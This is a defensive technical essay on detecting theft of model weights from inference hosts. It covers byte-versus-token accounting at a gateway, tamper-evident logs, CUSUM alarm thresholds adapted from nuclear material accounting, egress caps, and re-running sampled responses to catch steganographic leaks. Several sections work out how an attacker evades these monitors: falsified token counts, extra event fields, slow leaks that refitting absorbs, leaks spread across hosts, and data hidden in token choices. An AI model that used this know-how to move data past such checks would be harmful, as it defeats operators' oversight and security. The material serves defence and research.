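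A recount proves that the text crossed the gateway, but it doesn't prove that the model generated it. An attacker could send weights encoded as letters and digits. The gateway would count these as ordinary text and tokens, so the byte model would fully account for their bytes. Detecting this requires either an upper bound on how much text the host could have generated or re-running requests to check the tokens themselves.

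### A physical limit on tokens

An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs the model, can only do so many calculations per second, and a compromised operating system can't raise that limit. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses. Assume a host with eight accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token:

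**8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 40,000 tokens per second**

That is 144 million tokens an hour, so a report of 200 million would have to be false. But the host in these examples delivers 1 million, so a report could include 143 million invented tokens without exceeding the limit. At 355 bytes each, those tokens would account for 51 GB of egress. Real hosts generate far fewer tokens than this calculation allows, because they spend much of their time moving data between memory and processor.

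A limit measured under full load is tighter. If tests show that a host can't deliver more than 10 million tokens an hour, an attacker can invent at most 9 million in a quiet hour, which is still 3.2 GB.

The duration of each response gives a better limit, since the model has to finish one token, or a small group of them, before it starts the next. If the fastest response runs at 100 tokens per second, an answer that took five seconds can't contain more than 500 tokens, including hidden ones. The gateway can measure the duration itself. The attacker could raise this limit by delaying the end of each answer, but customers would notice the slower service.

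Cankaya suggests a more detailed version in which a simulation estimates how busy the processors and memory should have been and compares this with the number of tokens they produced. This is only an idea so far, and the working paper gives no figures for its accuracy.

### Trusted logs and paired requests

The comparison also needs a record that the host can't alter. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out what such a record has to guarantee. They study an attacker who fully controls the inference server and hides weights in its answers. Their defence re-runs a random sample of requests, but several of its trust assumptions apply equally to counting bytes:

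- The host can communicate with the outside only through an API server, which plays the role of the gateway here.
- A log outside the attacker's control records every input and output. New entries can be added but old ones can't be changed without leaving a trace.
- Every output belongs to an input, and a message without a matching input may not leave the data centre.

Rinberg and colleagues describe three ways to defeat the log. An attacker can send an answer without recording it, record a harmless answer while sending a different one, or change the record later. The gateway can prevent the first two by writing the log itself from the same bytes it forwards. If the host wrote the log and the gateway only stored it, the second attack would still work.

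For the third, the proposed solution is a Merkle tree, which combines many records into one fingerprint. The logging machine hashes each record, then each pair of hashes, until a single hash remains. Changing one digit in any record changes the final hash. The machine signs the hashes with a key that no other machine holds, and other systems keep copies of hashes they have seen. An attacker rewriting last week's token counts would have to change all those copies too.

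An operator can compare bytes using a log that records only each request's identifier, its times, the number of text bytes, events and tokens, and the host that answered. The operator can therefore keep these records for a long time without storing customers' conversations. Re-running requests, however, requires the full text.

Pairing each output with an input stops a host from sending data unprompted. Rinberg and colleagues call this a one-in-one-out policy and point out that someone outside then has to start every transfer. That gives the operator an account and an address to investigate. The policy works only if the gateway assigns the request identifiers, because otherwise the host could fabricate requests to match its messages.

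Even with pairing, a one-line question could get a one-gigabyte answer, so the gateway should also enforce the maximum answer length set in the request. The pairing rule needs exceptions for acknowledgements and telemetry, which don't answer any customer's request.

### One request through the whole arrangement

The arrangement below combines these parts. It is an engineering derivation, and each step could run on different equipment. For simplicity, we assume that the host handles one request at a time, and we ignore the fixed bytes per request.

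1. A client sends a prompt. The gateway gives the request an identifier, logs it with its limit of 1,000 tokens and forwards it to the host.
2. The host generates a 500-token answer and streams it to the gateway, one token per event. An attacker on the host also sends 18 kB of weights to another machine, and changes the usage record to 551 tokens to cover the extra bytes.
3. A tap on the host's cable counts everything the host sends.
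4. The gateway reads the stream, counts its text and events, recounts the tokens and adds the results to the log. It then builds new messages for the client from the text alone.
5. A separate machine collects the byte counts and the log and calculates the residual.

| Measurement | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens according to the host | 551 | Usage record |
| Tokens in the forwarded text | 500 | Gateway |
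| Text | 2,000 bytes | Gateway |
| Events | 500 | Gateway |
| Bytes leaving the host | 195,500 | Tap |
| Bytes arriving at the gateway | 177,500 | Switch port at the gateway |

The byte model predicts 195,605 bytes from the host's token count, which leaves no surplus and hides the leak. Using the gateway's count, it predicts 177,500 bytes, which leaves a surplus of 18,000. The difference between the two byte counts shows that the extra data went somewhere other than the gateway, and the 51 extra tokens show that the host's report is wrong. At 2,000 such requests an hour, the leak is 36 MB an hour.

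A firewall that lets the host connect only to the gateway would block this transfer. The attacker could then put the 18 kB into extra fields in the events. All 195,500 bytes would reach the gateway, but the byte model would predict only 177,500 if it used the *expected* size of an event's envelope. With the measured size, it would count the stolen data as normal overhead. Either way, the extra fields wouldn't reach the client, because the gateway builds new messages from the text.

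### Aligning the time windows

Many answers overlap on a busy host, so the comparing machine adds up bytes and tokens over fixed windows, which must be the same for both counts. At 355 MB an hour, a host sends about 99 kB per second, so a two-second clock difference can shift 0.2 MB from one window into the next. That is 3% of the traffic in a one-minute window and 0.06% in a one-hour window. The error doesn't build up, because bytes missing from one window appear in the next.

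Logging a response only when it ends causes a larger error. If a response streams for ten minutes and the gateway records all its tokens in the last minute, the first nine minutes show a surplus of bytes and the tenth shows a deficit. The gateway should therefore record tokens as they pass, for instance in ten-second totals for each request, and make any small correction from the final recount.

An attacker may also try to stop the measurements rather than falsify them. The machine that compares the counts should raise an alarm if a counter stops reporting, restarts or skips a reading, and it shouldn't fill the gap with an average. Hosts should have no network route to this machine, and its administrator accounts should be separate from those used to run the hosts.

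The gateway remains the most exposed part, because it handles traffic from the internet and from hosts that may be compromised. An attacker who controls both a host and the gateway can make the gateway report any token count. If the link between host and gateway is unencrypted, or the operator shares the encryption keys, a machine behind the tap can read the answers and recount the tokens independently, although this exposes customers' text to one more machine. A second byte counter on the gateway's internet side would show whether more data leaves the gateway than the answers, headers and padding account for.

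## Deciding when a surplus is suspicious

Even when the attacker can't falsify either count, the residual is rarely zero, so the operator has to decide which surpluses to investigate. The traffic figures in this section are illustrative, and the false-alarm rates are calculated assuming that random errors follow a normal distribution.

### Fitting the byte model on trusted traffic

Protocol rules give most of the sizes in the byte model, but the operator should check them against hosts it has good reason to trust. These could be a few machines with freshly installed software and no connection to customers, which answer recorded requests while a network tap counts the bytes they send. Least-squares regression then finds the sizes that best predict the measured totals.

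The test traffic should mix quiet and busy connections, streamed and whole replies, several languages, and options such as log-probabilities. Without this variety, every event might travel in its own packet, so the numbers of events and packets would always be equal. We could then fit the total of 351 bytes for an event and its headers, but not the split of 250 for the envelope and 101 for the headers. A wrong split would make the predictions wrong whenever several events share a packet.

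A formula usually fits the data used to fit it better than it fits new data. The operator should set aside part of the test traffic, fit the formula to the rest, and judge it by its residuals on the part set aside.

### Random error and constant bias

Random error varies from hour to hour and partly cancels out over time, while a constant bias adds up. Suppose 20 trusted hosts each deliver 1 million tokens an hour for 100 hours. Each host's hourly residuals have a standard deviation of 4 MB, so about two thirds of them lie within 4 MB of that host's average.

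Random error alone would give the averages of the 20 hosts a standard deviation of about 4 ÷ √100 = 0.4 MB. If their standard deviation is actually 1 MB, the rest is bias that differs between hosts, with a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.4²) ≈ 0.9 MB an hour. Burr, Bonner and colleagues separate the two kinds of error in the same way in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by comparing the variation within and between groups of measurements.

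| Period | Typical random error of one host | Typical bias of one host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 MB | 0.9 MB |
| 1 day | 20 MB | 22 MB |
| 30 days | 107 MB | 660 MB |

Over an hour the bias hardly matters, but over a month it is six times as large as the random error. An error that all 20 hosts share, such as a wrong envelope size, doesn't show up in this comparison because it moves every average by the same amount. It appears only in the overall average of the residuals, and only if the test traffic resembles real customer requests.

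### Small losses in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a thief could remove a little at a time. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they measure. The difference, called material unaccounted for, corresponds to the residual.

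*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up a material balance every five working days. One balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. Over 60 balances, the total has a standard deviation of 154 kg if the instruments keep the same calibration errors throughout, but only 20.8 kg if staff recalibrate them after every balance. Recalibration replaces one lasting bias with 60 independent errors, which partly cancel.

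A loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations to be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. That is 13 kg for a single balance. For all 60 balances, it is roughly 510 kg without recalibration and 69 kg with it.

A network tap can count every byte, whereas plutonium measurements are never exact. Most of the error on inference hosts therefore comes from the byte model, and the operator can reduce that error by adding missing terms. The statistics depend on honest data in both settings, and Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the plant doesn't falsify its records.

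### A threshold from an accepted false-alarm rate

The simplest test raises an alarm when one hour's surplus exceeds a fixed threshold. According to Burr and colleagues, nuclear accountants usually set the threshold at two to three standard deviations. This suits a plant with a modest number of balances, but an operator who tests 1,000 hosts every hour makes 24,000 decisions a day.

| Threshold | Surplus that raises an alarm | False alarms across 1,000 hosts |
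|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 12 MB | 32 a day |
| 4 standard deviations | 16 MB | 5 a week |
| 4.7 standard deviations | 19 MB | 1 a month |

If the security team can accept one false alarm a month, the threshold is 19 MB. The 36 MB leak from the earlier examples would almost certainly trigger an alarm in its first hour. A leak of 10 MB an hour would trigger one only when random error added about 9 MB, which would take three days on average.

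A threshold based on little data is less reliable than it looks. With a known standard deviation, a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations gives a 5% false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation is only an estimate and the inspector wants to be 99% sure of staying below 5%, Burr and colleagues calculate that the threshold has to be 3.74 with 10 measurements, 2.81 with 20 and 2.52 with 30.

Bias makes this problem worse, because repeated measurements with the same bias add little new information. In one of their examples, the data consist of ten measurements from each of three inspection periods, with random and systematic errors of equal size. A threshold of 1.65 then has only a 38% chance of keeping the false-alarm rate below 5%. Similarly, an operator learns more from measuring 50 trusted hosts for two days than from measuring two trusted hosts for 50 days.

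Real traffic also has more extreme hours than the bell curve predicts, for instance when one faulty client sends thousands of requests, so the operator should count how often the trusted hosts actually exceed the threshold. Even a large test gives only a rough check on an event expected once in 720,000 host-hours.

### Adding up small surpluses

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, catches leaks that are too small to stand out in any single hour. It keeps a running sum, *S*, which starts at zero:

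**S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k)**

Here *r_t* is the residual in hour *t*. Every hour, the test adds the residual to the running sum, *S_t*, and subtracts a fixed allowance, *k*. If the result is negative, the test resets the sum to zero, so low residuals in quiet hours can't offset a later leak. The test raises an alarm when *S_t* exceeds a limit, *h*.

For normally distributed errors, Avenhaus and colleagues set *k* halfway between the average residual without a loss and the average with the loss the test is meant to detect. An operator looking for a leak of 8 MB an hour would set *k* to 4 MB. With random errors of 4 MB and *h* at 24 MB, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per host every 838,000 hours, or about one every five weeks across 1,000 hosts.

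In the following series, a leak of 10 MB an hour starts in hour 5:

| Hour | Residual *r_t* | Calculation | *S_t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 MB | 0 + 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 MB | 0 − 5 − 4 = −9 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 MB | 0 + 6 − 4 | 2 MB |
| 4 | −2 MB | 2 − 2 − 4 = −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 MB | 0 + 12 − 4 | 8 MB |
| 6 | 7 MB | 8 + 7 − 4 | 11 MB |
| 7 | 15 MB | 11 + 15 − 4 | 22 MB |
| 8 | 9 MB | 22 + 9 − 4 | 27 MB, alarm |

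No single hour reaches the 19 MB threshold, but the sum passes 24 MB in the fourth hour of the leak. On average, the CUSUM takes between four and five hours to detect a leak of this size, while the hourly threshold takes three days at a similar false-alarm rate.

The sum also helps to date the leak. The usual estimate is that the change came just after the sum was last zero. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) applies this estimate to measurements of ash in coal, where the alarm came at observation 235 and the sum was last zero at observation 214. In the series above, the sum was last zero in hour 4, which correctly puts the start of the leak in hour 5.

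*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) notes that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected delay if the distributions with and without a diversion are known exactly. An operator can measure the distribution without a leak, but has to guess how much an attacker will send. Any CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator chooses an average time between false alarms. Some other tests limit the chance of ever raising one, including those that the next section applies to the model's choice of tokens.

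### Slow leaks

A leak of 1 MB an hour is well below the allowance of 4 MB, and this CUSUM would take nearly five years on average to detect it on one host. But a thousand hosts leaking at that rate would together send out a terabyte in 42 days.

A second CUSUM with a smaller allowance can detect slow leaks sooner. With *k* at 0.5 MB and *h* at 158 MB, the false-alarm rate is about the same and the average delay falls to 12 days. But the operator must know each host's bias to well within 0.5 MB an hour, or the bias alone can set off the alarm. In the example with the trusted hosts, 100 hours of traffic gave a host's bias only to within about 0.4 MB an hour, so this test would need considerably more traffic.

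Nuclear accountants face the same choice between speed and sensitivity. Avenhaus and colleagues show that if a thief spreads a loss over time in the way that is hardest to detect, a single test of the total at the end gives the best guaranteed chance of detection, but that may be far too late to act. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, therefore judged tests by the expected time to detection and the probability of catching an abrupt loss. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) compares yearly tests with frequent ones and argues that near-real-time accounting calls for a decision whenever new data arrive.

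A common compromise is to run CUSUM tests with different settings side by side. *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr and Hamada, 2014) applies a joint CUSUM test to detect diversion over long periods. But each additional test adds false alarms, so Avenhaus and colleagues advise against running every available test at once. An operator who accepts one false alarm a month and runs three tests should set each test to produce about one false alarm every three months.

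### How refitting can absorb a leak

Subtracting the bias can make a test much more sensitive. Avenhaus and colleagues simulated a loss of 50 kg, spread evenly over 40 of the 60 balances, starting with the eleventh. A CUSUM on the raw balances detected the loss 9.4% of the time, hardly better than the 5% false-alarm rate. When they subtracted from each balance the value predicted from the earlier ones, detection rose to 95.7%.

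The first ten balances were free of losses, so they could reveal the plant's bias. A loss already under way at the start would have looked like part of the bias. The same can happen on an inference host if the operator keeps refitting the byte model to recent production traffic.

Suppose the operator refits the model every week, and an attacker leaks 1 MB an hour from each host in the first week, 2 MB in the second and 3 MB in the third. Each refit adds the previous week's leak to the prediction, so the residual never exceeds 1 MB an hour. After three weeks, each host has leaked about 1 GB of weights, so 1,000 hosts have leaked about 1 TB.

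Nuclear plant staff recalibrate an instrument by measuring a sample whose content they already know. An operator can do the equivalent by rerunning the test requests on trusted hosts. The operator should refit only after a documented change, such as a new model release, and should be able to explain the difference. A new usage field could account for 13 more bytes per event, but "traffic has gone up lately" is not an explanation. Keeping the old byte-prediction model running also helps, because a slow leak will show up as a growing gap between its predictions and the measured bytes.

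### Single hosts and the whole fleet

Independent errors largely cancel when the operator adds up byte counts from many hosts. One host has a random error of 4 MB on 355 MB, or 1.1%. For 1,000 hosts, the random error is 4 × √1,000 ≈ 126 MB on 355 GB, or 0.04%. The operator can therefore detect a leak spread across all the hosts much better from the fleet total, but can miss a large leak from one host.

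| Leak | Size on each leaking host | Size in the fleet total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB an hour from each of 1,000 hosts | 0.25 standard deviations | 7.9 standard deviations |
| 100 MB an hour from one host | 25 standard deviations | 0.8 standard deviations |

An attacker can also spread the leak across some of the hosts, rather than using one host or the whole fleet. If 30 hosts each leak 5 MB an hour, the leak is only about 1.2 standard deviations on each host and in the fleet total, but nearly seven in a subtotal for those 30 hosts. The operator should therefore also test groups that an attacker might take over together, such as hosts with the same software version or the same administrator. Rinberg and colleagues discuss a similar choice, whether a security team should add up suspicious tokens by user, by request or by hardware. They conclude that no rule is right for every case, because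 the defender doesn't know how the attacker will divide the theft.

A bias shared by every host doesn't average out when traffic is summed across the fleet. If the byte model underestimates every host's traffic by 0.5%, the fleet shows a constant surplus of 1.8 GB an hour. That is more than the 1 GB an hour from the evenly spread leak in the table, so the operator can't tell whether the surplus comes from model error or theft.

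Comparing production hosts with each other removes this bias but also hides any leak they all share. It is better to compare them with a few trusted hosts that run the same software and answer copies of real requests. The byte model makes the same error on both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the production hosts are sending something the trusted hosts are not.

### How much a 2% error can hide

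The fleet in this example is busier than the earlier ones. It has 1,000 hosts that each deliver 2,000 tokens per second, and the operator can't tell a 2% surplus from an error in the byte model. The slack, meaning the number of bytes an attacker can send each day without standing out, is:

**hosts × tokens per second × 86,400 seconds × bytes per token × error**

At 355 bytes per token, the figure for streaming one token per event, the slack is about 1.2 TB a day:

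**1,000 × 2,000 × 86,400 × 355 × 0.02 ≈ 1.2 TB**

If the hosts send only plain text at 4 bytes per token, it falls to about 14 GB:

**1,000 × 2,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 0.02 ≈ 14 GB**

At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights takes 72 days. But researchers reported in 2026 that an attacker could compress a language model's weights 16- to 100-fold with minimal trade-offs. A 16-fold reduction turns 1 TB into 62.5 GB and cuts the transfer time to 4.5 days.

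| Bytes per token | Normal daily egress | Daily slack | Time for 1 TB | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | 61 TB | 1.2 TB | 20 hours | 1.2 hours | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 0.69 TB | 14 GB | 72 days | 4.5 days | 17 hours |

The 4-byte row is a little optimistic because it leaves out packet headers. At 5.5 bytes per token, the figure for a whole reply, a terabyte would take 53 days, or 3.3 days after 16-fold compression. Both rows also assume a 2% error, but the actual error depends on how the operator counts the text.

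A small percentage of a very large flow can still be a large amount, which is a familiar difficulty in nuclear safeguards. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the International Atomic Energy Agency couldn't meet its detection goals at plants with a large throughput of plutonium. Operators of inference hosts can at least reduce the flow by sending tokens in a compact format. If they kept sending 355 bytes per token, they would have to reduce the error from 2% to about 0.02% to get the same 14 GB slack, which is probably much harder.

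### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by how much time the defender has to respond. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, so an incident-response team may be able to stop it. A slow leak takes months or years, and by the time the thief has the whole model, it may have lost much of its value.

In one example of a fast leak, 10,000 servers each send out a different ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each share is 100 MB, or 0.8 gigabits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry that in 0.08 seconds.

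In practice, all those hosts would share the data centre's outside connection. At 1 terabit per second, the whole theft would take eight seconds. Accounting that totals bytes every hour, or even every minute, would record the theft only after it had finished, so only a limit set beforehand can stop it.

A limit on each host's egress helps less when normal traffic is bulky. A host that streams 1 million tokens an hour sends about 99 kB per second. If its limit is twice that, it can send an extra 100 MB in about 17 minutes. If it sends whole replies at 5.5 bytes per token instead, and the limit is still twice its normal traffic, sending the extra 100 MB takes about 18 hours.

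### Is a hard cap enough?

A hard cap is attractive because it is simple and doesn't depend on anything the hosts report. Accounting adds software that somebody has to maintain and defend, and its false alarms take up the security team's time. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes egress limits as a backstop that gives defenders time to detect and respond to an attack, and points out that detection no longer matters once an attacker has taken the whole model in one operation.

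But a cap has to allow for the busiest moments. Suppose the fleet from the slack example sends plain text and its cap is twice the average traffic, or about 1.4 TB a day. An attacker who blocks every customer's answers can take 1 TB in 17 hours. A reader's comment under the post asks whether someone would notice every request failing for a whole day. The attacker could instead leave the answers alone and use only the spare capacity of 0.69 TB a day. Taking the 1 TB would then require 35 hours, or a little over two hours if the weights are compressed 16-fold. The traffic would stay within the cap, and customers would notice nothing.

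Accounting would reveal this theft within the first hour, because the hosts would be sending about twice as many bytes as expected from their token counts. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to stay within the slack of 14 GB a day. An attacker who didn't mind being detected could take the weights faster, but only up to the cap.

How much accounting adds depends on the size of the output relative to the weights. In a sealed enclave that sends out very little, a cap alone may make stealing the weights take years. A cap protects small secrets much less. The post gives the example of a 100 MB adapter trained on private data, on a system that sends out 1 GB a day and is capped at that amount. An attacker could take the adapter in 2.4 hours under the cap alone. Accounting with a 2% error would let the attacker hide only 20 MB a day, so a hidden theft would take five days.

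A public service should probably use both, with the cap first. The operator should set the cap so that stealing the compressed weights takes longer than detecting and stopping the theft. At 1.4 TB a day, the 62.5 GB of compressed weights could leave in about an hour, which is too little time for most security teams. If the hosts compressed their answers to 1.4 bits per token, normal output would fall to about 30 GB a day before headers. A cap of twice that would give the team about 25 hours.

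### What should follow an alarm

The first response should be automatic, because people may need an hour to look at the alarm. It should also be mild, because if every alarm shut down the service, one false alarm a month would be very disruptive, and an attacker could cause outages by sending a few extra bytes. A reasonable first step is to send new requests to other hosts and lower the affected host's limit to what it needs to finish its remaining answers. If many hosts raise alarms together, the limit on the whole fleet should fall as well.

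Rinberg and colleagues list several graded responses to suspicious tokens, and some also suit a surplus of bytes. An operator can log small anomalies and look for patterns, or slow particular users or processors in proportion to how suspicious their traffic is. For the most sensitive hosts, a checking machine could hold each response until its size has passed the test, although customers would wait longer.

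Staff should then look for an ordinary cause. In the coal example, an apparent outlier turned out to be a typing error in a spreadsheet. On an inference host, the cause might be a new software version, a restarted counter, or a customer who has begun to request log-probabilities. The explanation should account for all the surplus bytes. If a new field adds 13 bytes to each of a million events, it explains 13 MB of a 36 MB surplus, and the team still has to explain the other 23 MB.

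If no explanation fits, the flow records can show where the bytes went, and the CUSUM's last zero gives a likely starting time. Adding up the residuals from then on gives a rough estimate of the loss. In the worked series, the residuals from hours 5 to 8 add up to 43 MB, close to the 40 MB that leaked. The team should disconnect the host but leave it running, because a restart would erase evidence in its memory. It can also replay the host's logged requests on a trusted machine and compare the byte counts.

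A confirmed leak from one host is a reason to examine every host with the same software or credentials, because the attacker may have started elsewhere with a smaller leak. The team should also search older records for surpluses to the same destination and add them to the estimate.

When Avenhaus and colleagues wrote in 1985, nuclear inspectors had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm. An operator should write one before the first alarm and specify who may cut off a host that is serving customers. The procedure should also forbid closing a case by raising the threshold or refitting the model to the suspicious traffic, since either would let the same leak continue without another alarm.

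## Theft hidden inside normal token output

An attacker who controls a host can steal data without sending extra bytes. At most points in an answer, the model has several reasonable words to choose from, and the attacker can steer those choices to encode information for an accomplice who receives the answer. Hiding a message in innocent-looking content this way is called steganography.

Comparing bytes with tokens can't detect theft hidden inside normal token output, however accurate both counts are. The customer gets a fluent answer of ordinary length, the gateway counts its text and tokens correctly, and the byte model accounts for every byte, leaving a residual of zero.

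### The most a response can carry

A choice between two options carries one bit of information, and a choice among eight carries three. A response can't carry more information than its possible token sequences allow:

**maximum hidden bits = tokens × log₂(vocabulary size)**

Each token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits, as calculated earlier. A host that delivers 1 million tokens an hour can therefore hide at most 2.2 MB in an hour's output, which is too little for the 36 MB leak in the earlier examples. The attacker can hide more only by delivering more tokens, which the gateway counts, so a correct token count limits this kind of theft but doesn't prevent it.

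An attacker who used all 17.6 bits per token would send gibberish. Text that reads like the model's normal output can hide only about as many bits as an ideal compressor would need to store that output. The earlier compression results for Mistral-7B, 2.7 bits per token or 1.4 with adapters, therefore roughly indicate how much data readable text could hide. The next table applies them to the busy fleet from the previous section, which delivers about 173 billion tokens a day.

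| Limit on the attacker | Bits per token | Fleet total per day | Time for 1 TB | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token allowed | 17.6 | 380 GB | 2.6 days | 4 hours |
| Readable text, base model's estimate | 2.7 | 58 GB | 17 days | 26 hours |
| Readable text, adapted model's estimate | 1.4 | 30 GB | 33 days | 2 days |

If the same fleet sends plain text and the byte model has a 2% error, an attacker can send out 14 GB a day without the comparison detecting it. An attacker could hide two to four times as much in readable text, and further improvements to the byte model would not prevent that.

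The times in the table assume that accomplices receive every response. If their accounts receive only 1% of the fleet's tokens, the 17 days become nearly five years. An attacker therefore needs many accounts or very heavy use, which the operator can also look for.

### Re-running responses on a trusted machine

Inference verification checks the tokens themselves. It relies on a model's random choices being repeatable. The host's software generates random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should choose the same tokens.

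Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, whose trusted log appeared in an earlier section, built their defence on this. With the gateway as the logging machine, it works as follows:

1. The gateway creates a seed for each request and sends it to the host with the prompt. It logs the prompt, the response, the seed, the model version and the sampling settings.
2. A trusted machine, the verifier, draws a random sample of logged responses. The selection has to be secret, because an attacker who could predict it would leave those responses alone.
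3. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the logged response together, which gives the next-token probabilities at every position.
4. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to work out which token the host should have chosen.
5. It compares this token with the one the host sent. If they differ, it estimates whether a small numerical difference could explain the mismatch.

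The verifier checks each position against the text the host actually sent instead of writing a new answer, because one harmless difference in a new answer would change everything after it. If the host wrote "the cat sat on" and the verifier wrote "the cat sat beside", the rest of the two texts would have little in common. Checking also uses hardware more efficiently than generating an answer, since the verifier processes all the positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain at three to five times for short texts.

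The log should contain token IDs as well as text, because an unusual split of a word would otherwise look like a mismatch. The verifier also needs any hidden reasoning, since the answer's tokens depend on it.

The verifier needs only a small sample. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, about 460 randomly drawn responses will include at least one altered response with 99% probability, whether the service sends a million responses a day or a billion. The verifier has to draw 12,460 to include at least 100 altered responses with the same probability. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification processor for every 200,000 or so inference processors would be enough. But sampling only helps if the verifier can recognize an altered response.

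### Why honest machines disagree

Two uncompromised machines can calculate slightly different probabilities because of rounding, the same problem that can garble arithmetic coding. This usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens are almost tied.

vLLM chooses tokens by adding a random offset, derived from the seed, to the model's score for each token. The token with the highest total wins. Here is an invented example:

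| Possible next token | Model's score | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cable | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| wire | 4.60 | 0.68 | 5.28 |
| cord | 3.90 | 0.50 | 4.40 |

The verifier expects "cable". An honest host would send "wire" if rounding on the host raised the total for "wire" by 0.03. It would send "cord" only if rounding shifted the totals by 0.90, which is much harder to believe.

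To see how often this happens, Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and arranged the answers as a tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from serving conditions, such as how many requests a machine handles at once.

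Mismatches also occur on honest hosts, so checking a handful of tokens proves little. *DiFR* (2025), a related paper on detecting wrongly configured models, recommends comparing tokens in batches of 5,000 to 10,000. The result applies to the whole batch, so if each answer were 500 tokens long, it wouldn't show which of the 10 to 20 answers was at fault. A second method in the paper, Activation-DiFR, checks the model's internal calculations and can detect minor numerical changes from a single token. It doesn't check how the host picks a token from the results, so it would miss a host that calculates honestly and then sends a different token.

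### How far verification narrows the channel

Rinberg and colleagues didn't test a particular attack. They calculated the most that any attack could send without the verifier objecting, which makes the result independent of the attacker's ingenuity. Their method sorts each token into one of three classes:

- A **safe** token is one that an honest host with this seed could plausibly have chosen. If only one token is plausible, the choice carries no information, and if two are, it carries at most one bit.
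- A **suspicious** token is implausible given the seed but ranks high among the model's own candidates. With a cutoff at rank eight, it carries at most three bits.
- A **dangerous** token is implausible and ranks lower. It could carry as much as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

The experiments used answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, generated by Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. The reported slowdown is at least 200-fold, so a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year.

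With a vocabulary of 200,000, 0.5% is about 0.09 bits per token. The fleet in the table could then leak about 1.9 GB a day. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take around 17 months, but compressing them 16-fold would cut that to 33 days.

The 200-fold figure overstates the reduction because its baseline is an attacker who can send any token, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch that attacker anyway. Readable text might hide 1.4 to 2.7 bits, so 0.09 bits is a reduction of roughly 15- to 30-fold. The actual reduction could be larger, because the 0.5% is an upper limit. It assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and can reproduce the model's exact probabilities outside the company, and a real attacker would probably achieve less.

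The method classed fewer than one in 10,000 honest tokens as dangerous, a false-positive rate below 0.01%. At a rate of 0.01%, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would still contain a token classed as dangerous, so an operator can't treat every such token as theft.

Tests with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens showed only a minor loss of accuracy. The tests didn't include speculative decoding, which many services use. To handle it, the verifier would have to reproduce the rules for accepting drafted tokens, and looser rules would let an attacker hide more data in the output.

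### Evidence that can be checked after every response

A patient attacker changes so few tokens that no single response looks unusual. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this by adding up evidence across whole responses.

Their test records seven yes-or-no events for each response. The first is whether the response contains any mismatch, which alone reveals little because between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. The other six count only mismatches where the gap between the two highest totals exceeded a set size, because rounding seldom causes a mismatch where the gap is wide. In the example above, the gap between "cable" and "wire" is 0.02, so a mismatch there would count only towards the first event.

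The researchers used 125 responses to set the gap sizes and another 125 to measure how often honest responses trigger each event. They then raised each measured rate to a cautious upper estimate, *q*, because 125 responses might show too few events by chance.

The evidence for each event starts at 1, and each response updates it:

**new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))**

*A* is 1 if the response triggers the event and 0 if it doesn't. λ sets how strongly the response counts and depends only on earlier responses. This has the same form as the running score that Velasco and colleagues used to audit token counts.

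Suppose *q* is 10% and λ stays at 2. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and a response without it multiplies the evidence by 0.8. If six of the first eight responses trigger the event, the evidence might develop like this:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Evidence | 2.8 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 39 | 110 | 308 |

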